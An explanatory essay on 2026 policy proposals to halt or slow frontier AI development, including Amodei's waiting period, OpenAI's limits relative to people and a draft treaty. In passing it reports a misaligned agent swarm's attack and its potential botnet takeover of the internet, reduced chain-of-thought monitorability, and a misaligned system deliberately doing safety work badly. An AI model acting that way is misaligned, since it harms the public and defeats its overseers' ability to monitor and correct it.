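Amodei wants a legal speed limit. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Companies have used AI for years in mundane parts of their research, such as writing data-filtering code. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a principled line somewhere between the two, and a waiting period avoids the need to define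 how much automation is too much.

The wait slows research more when new models appear more quickly, which is useful if the worry is runaway acceleration. If a company finishes training a model every 75 days, a 14-day wait lets its researchers use the newest one for 61 of those days. A 60-day wait leaves them 15 days, and with a 90-day wait, the next model is finished before they may use the current one.

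The effect would still be modest. Lifland's modelling suggests that if a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by making many small updates.

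On 30 November Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's safety and security staff may use a new model immediately and that Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Exempting safety work is sensible, but somebody has to decide which work qualifies, and some research, such as getting models to follow instructions, makes them both safer and more useful.

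Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid automation, he would expect AI research to be automated about two weeks later and white-collar work about four weeks later.

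Another of Amodei's principles amounts to a conditional halt. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would stop individual models, whereas Amodei objects to stopping AI development as a whole, but the distinction would disappear if every leading company's next model were over the threshold.

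### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each successive threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Amodei's thresholds concern models whose safeguards have not kept up, whereas Altman and Brockman would limit even a system with the right goals, although they would raise the limit over time.

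Their first threshold depends on monitorability, or whether people can still keep track of what a model is doing. As Constantin points out, they do not say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, dismisses the threshold as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a promise to stop when monitoring fails would be a real limit if OpenAI kept it. But OpenAI released Astra despite its weaker chain-of-thought monitoring, so the company evidently accepts some loss of monitorability.

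"Relative to people" is also hard to measure. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman's statement that the limits can increase "as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, better AI would raise the limit on AI. Perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure, offers no useful human reference point either. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports that people were already worse at the task than small versions of GPT-3.

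| Proposal | What sets off the halt | What stops | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Nothing further; it was to start at once | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers, or governments if they refused | At least six months |
| Global Call | Red lines that governments have yet to choose | Whatever the lines forbid | Governments | Not specified |
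| Draft treaty | The treaty taking effect | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and related research | A coalition led by the US and China | A judgement that superintelligence can be safe |
| Lifland's pause | Nothing further; it would start at once | AI research and development | The US government, then a treaty | High confidence in safety, or failed talks |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Its use in capabilities research | A government agency | 60 to 90 days at first |
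| Amodei's blocking power | A capability threshold | Training or deployment of that model | Government | Matching safeguards |
| OpenAI's limits | Thresholds relative to people | Progress beyond the threshold | Not specified | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

Only Amodei's waiting period has a fixed length, so anyone could check when it ends. The 2023 letter set only a minimum length, and the other proposals either specify no end or require someone to judge that AI has become safe enough.

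### The case for a conditional halt

Supporters of a halt at a capability threshold need four premises:

- P1: Past some level of capability, AI is too dangerous to develop further without better safeguards.
- P2: People can recognise that level before a model causes a catastrophe.
- P3: A halt can be made to hold for long enough to matter.
- P4: People will use the time to make AI safer.
- Conclusion: Developers and governments should commit now to halting at that level until the safeguards are ready.

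As with other if-then commitments, sceptics can accept the conclusion cheaply.

### Does danger rise with capability?

Amodei objects to thinking of AI risk as a roll of the dice, mainly because the size of the risk depends on what developers do. A powerful, carefully trained model may be safer than a weaker one that has learned harmful behavior, so a capability score alone doesn't measure danger.

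His account of the Hugging Face attack nevertheless supports P1, which requires only that greater capability brings greater danger when safeguards stay the same. He argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

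Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about how good safeguards can get. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei's strategy makes sense only if operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a halt should begin at a lower capability level than Amodei thinks, and it would last much longer.

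### Can anyone recognise the level?

P2 looks like the weakest premise after the events of 2026. OpenAI did not recognise how dangerous the Hugging Face prototype and Astra might be until it had built them, and METR's hardest software tasks no longer show the upper limit of what the best models can do.

Supporters could propose that the halt start as soon as a developer can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI activated their stronger safeguards at roughly this point. Stopping then would greatly reduce the chance of stopping too late, but developers have already reached this point for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. With a threshold that low, a conditional halt might have to start immediately, and sceptics could no longer sign it without giving up much.

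The draft treaty avoids this problem by capping the operations used in training, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous model. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations exceeds the cap whatever the resulting model can do. The treaty would also stop many harmless models, so its members would have to accept in advance that the danger justifies this.

### Can a halt hold?

#### Rivals and China

A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff to those that continue. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's September halt came "at a real competitive cost", though they do not estimate it. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki as promising that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if it has to, but warning that it cannot solve the problem alone.

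American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei. The treaty's drafters similarly expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up around six months into an American pause. They think someone else would probably catch up after a couple of years if the two countries made a deal without enforcement elsewhere. Even Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead if it slowed the company's progress by the full six weeks.

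Lifland and his colleagues reply that a pause in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American weights and methods, so a pause would leave them less to copy. This is plausible while China is behind but becomes less relevant as the gap closes. Mowshowitz and Amodei argue that the United States can restrain China in other ways, including tighter controls on chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

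These replies justify a short halt better than a long one. Lifland himself believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so his plan depends on an international agreement. An early pause might help get one by showing that the United States would make real sacrifices. But it might also weaken the American position, since China could prolong the talks while it caught up. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

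In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of an international mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American reports that the company pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic has since postponed a training run, which is some evidence against his view but does not show that the company is willing to stop.

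#### Antitrust law

Competing companies that agree to limit their products may break antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers have already sued the four companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

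This objection applies mainly to private agreements. A company that stops by its own decision has made no agreement with a competitor, and one that stops because the law requires it is in a much stronger position than one that obeys a pact with its rivals. OpenAI's proposal is the most exposed to the objection, because it asks laboratories to agree on shared limits and, as Faisal notes, does not mention government involvement. However, Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

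### Would the time be used well?

Amodei now sees a use for a pause that he did not see in 2023. He thinks current models are capable enough to reveal how alignment fails, and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own delay gives some early evidence that such time can be put to use. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count gives little indication of how serious the issues were, but the delay did change what the staff worked on.

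The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, gives a more general reply in *AI for AI Safety* (2025). He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can do a lot of useful safety work but cannot yet overpower people. Restraint at that stage would give researchers more time with the systems that can help them most. This is also an argument for stopping at a threshold rather than as early as possible.

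According to Carlsmith, this could fail if people cannot tell good AI-written safety research from bad, or if a misaligned system deliberately does the work badly. The same systems can also speed up capabilities research, so a developer would have to keep most of the systems' effort on safety. Companies would probably not do this if a halt left it to their discretion.

#### Chips and methods pile up

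If governments banned large training runs for two years but let research into better methods continue, the same chips could do the work of 3 to 40 times as many by the end of the ban, at the rates of improvement Epoch AI estimates. Companies might also have bought more chips by then. Lifting the ban could therefore cause the sudden jump in ability that Stein-Perlman fears from any limit on models, with no intermediate models to learn from.

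Banning large experiments would probably slow the research, so these figures may be too high. A sudden jump could still be worse than steady growth, even if it happened later. The treaty's research restrictions and chip monitoring are meant to prevent such a jump. Governments could also lift a halt in stages, for example by allowing training runs to double in size every few months. Lifland, like Stein-Perlman, would rather cap the compute used in research than set thresholds for finished models.

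#### Lost benefits

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt would delay such cures.

The disagreement depends on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about six million more deaths. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. On this rough calculation, a one-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, and a 20-year halt if it reduced it by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

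These reductions will seem plausible to people who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, but not to those who consider it very unlikely. Even if the risk is high, a halt might not reduce it if it only lets a less careful developer take the lead. The treaty would preserve some benefits by letting people use existing models, including for medical research.

#### Nobody has agreed on when to restart

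In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. The statement included no test for either condition, so a few dissenting experts could keep the ban in place forever, or a government could declare a consensus when it wanted to proceed with development.

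The safety documentation that OpenAI now wants for training runs could also be used to justify restarting after a halt. Ideally it would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. If a halt began tomorrow and companies needed a safety case of that quality to restart, probably none could do so soon.

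A proposal for a halt should specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The halt could expire on a fixed date unless an independent body renewed it, or continue until that body lifted it. In most unclear cases, development would resume under the first rule but not the second. An indefinite halt makes more sense where a mistake would be irreversible, but it is harder to persuade companies and governments to accept one.

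### A threshold, an immediate halt or a speed limit

Supporters of an immediate halt doubt that anyone will recognise a threshold in time, and think a speed limit would add months when the problem will take years to solve. Lifland considers the waiting period a good first step but wants a longer one. He also agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Amodei wants a well-defined process for this that avoids arbitrary judgements, whereas Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still prefer a government to make them, because companies have too large a stake in the outcome.

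Supporters of a speed limit say that a full stop would help authoritarian states and delay the benefits of AI. They can also point out that their rule is easier to apply. An evaluator inside the company could check when a model finished training and search company records for capabilities research that used the model too early, without deciding whether it was dangerous. The evaluator would still have to decide which models were significantly more capable than the last and which projects counted as capabilities research.

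People who want a threshold can object that a speed limit delays dangerous models without stopping them. A model that arrives three months late is just as dangerous unless somebody has used the time well. They can also argue that an immediate halt gives up useful progress before the danger justifies it, which is close to Altman and Brockman's view that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

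These policies are compatible, and some proposals combine them. Amodei wants both a waiting period and thresholds, and Lifland and his colleagues would start with a pause and then replace it with longer-lasting rules. A speed limit could begin soon and give governments slightly more time to prepare a halt. Because the estimated delays are so short, it seems better to use a speed limit this way than as a substitute for a halt. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Someone could support that request without having decided whether or when to stop.

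### The positions of Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed a halt at any threshold. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its own account that AI should remain "always under human control".

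The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Such a commitment would limit how AI is used, but would not stop either country from training a more capable model.

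American domestic policy leans against a mandatory halt. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, supported Amodei's first essay within hours, according to Parekh, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and Washington called it a hoax. Terry, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), says Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

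Like OpenAI's principle, "always under human control" is a standard with no measure or cut-off. The two governments could make it more exact without first agreeing to stop anything. For example, each could promise to tell the other through the incident channel when one of its companies can no longer rule out that a model has crossed an agreed threshold. They would then have to define the threshold together, and would learn whether they can apply it the same way before any halt depends on it.
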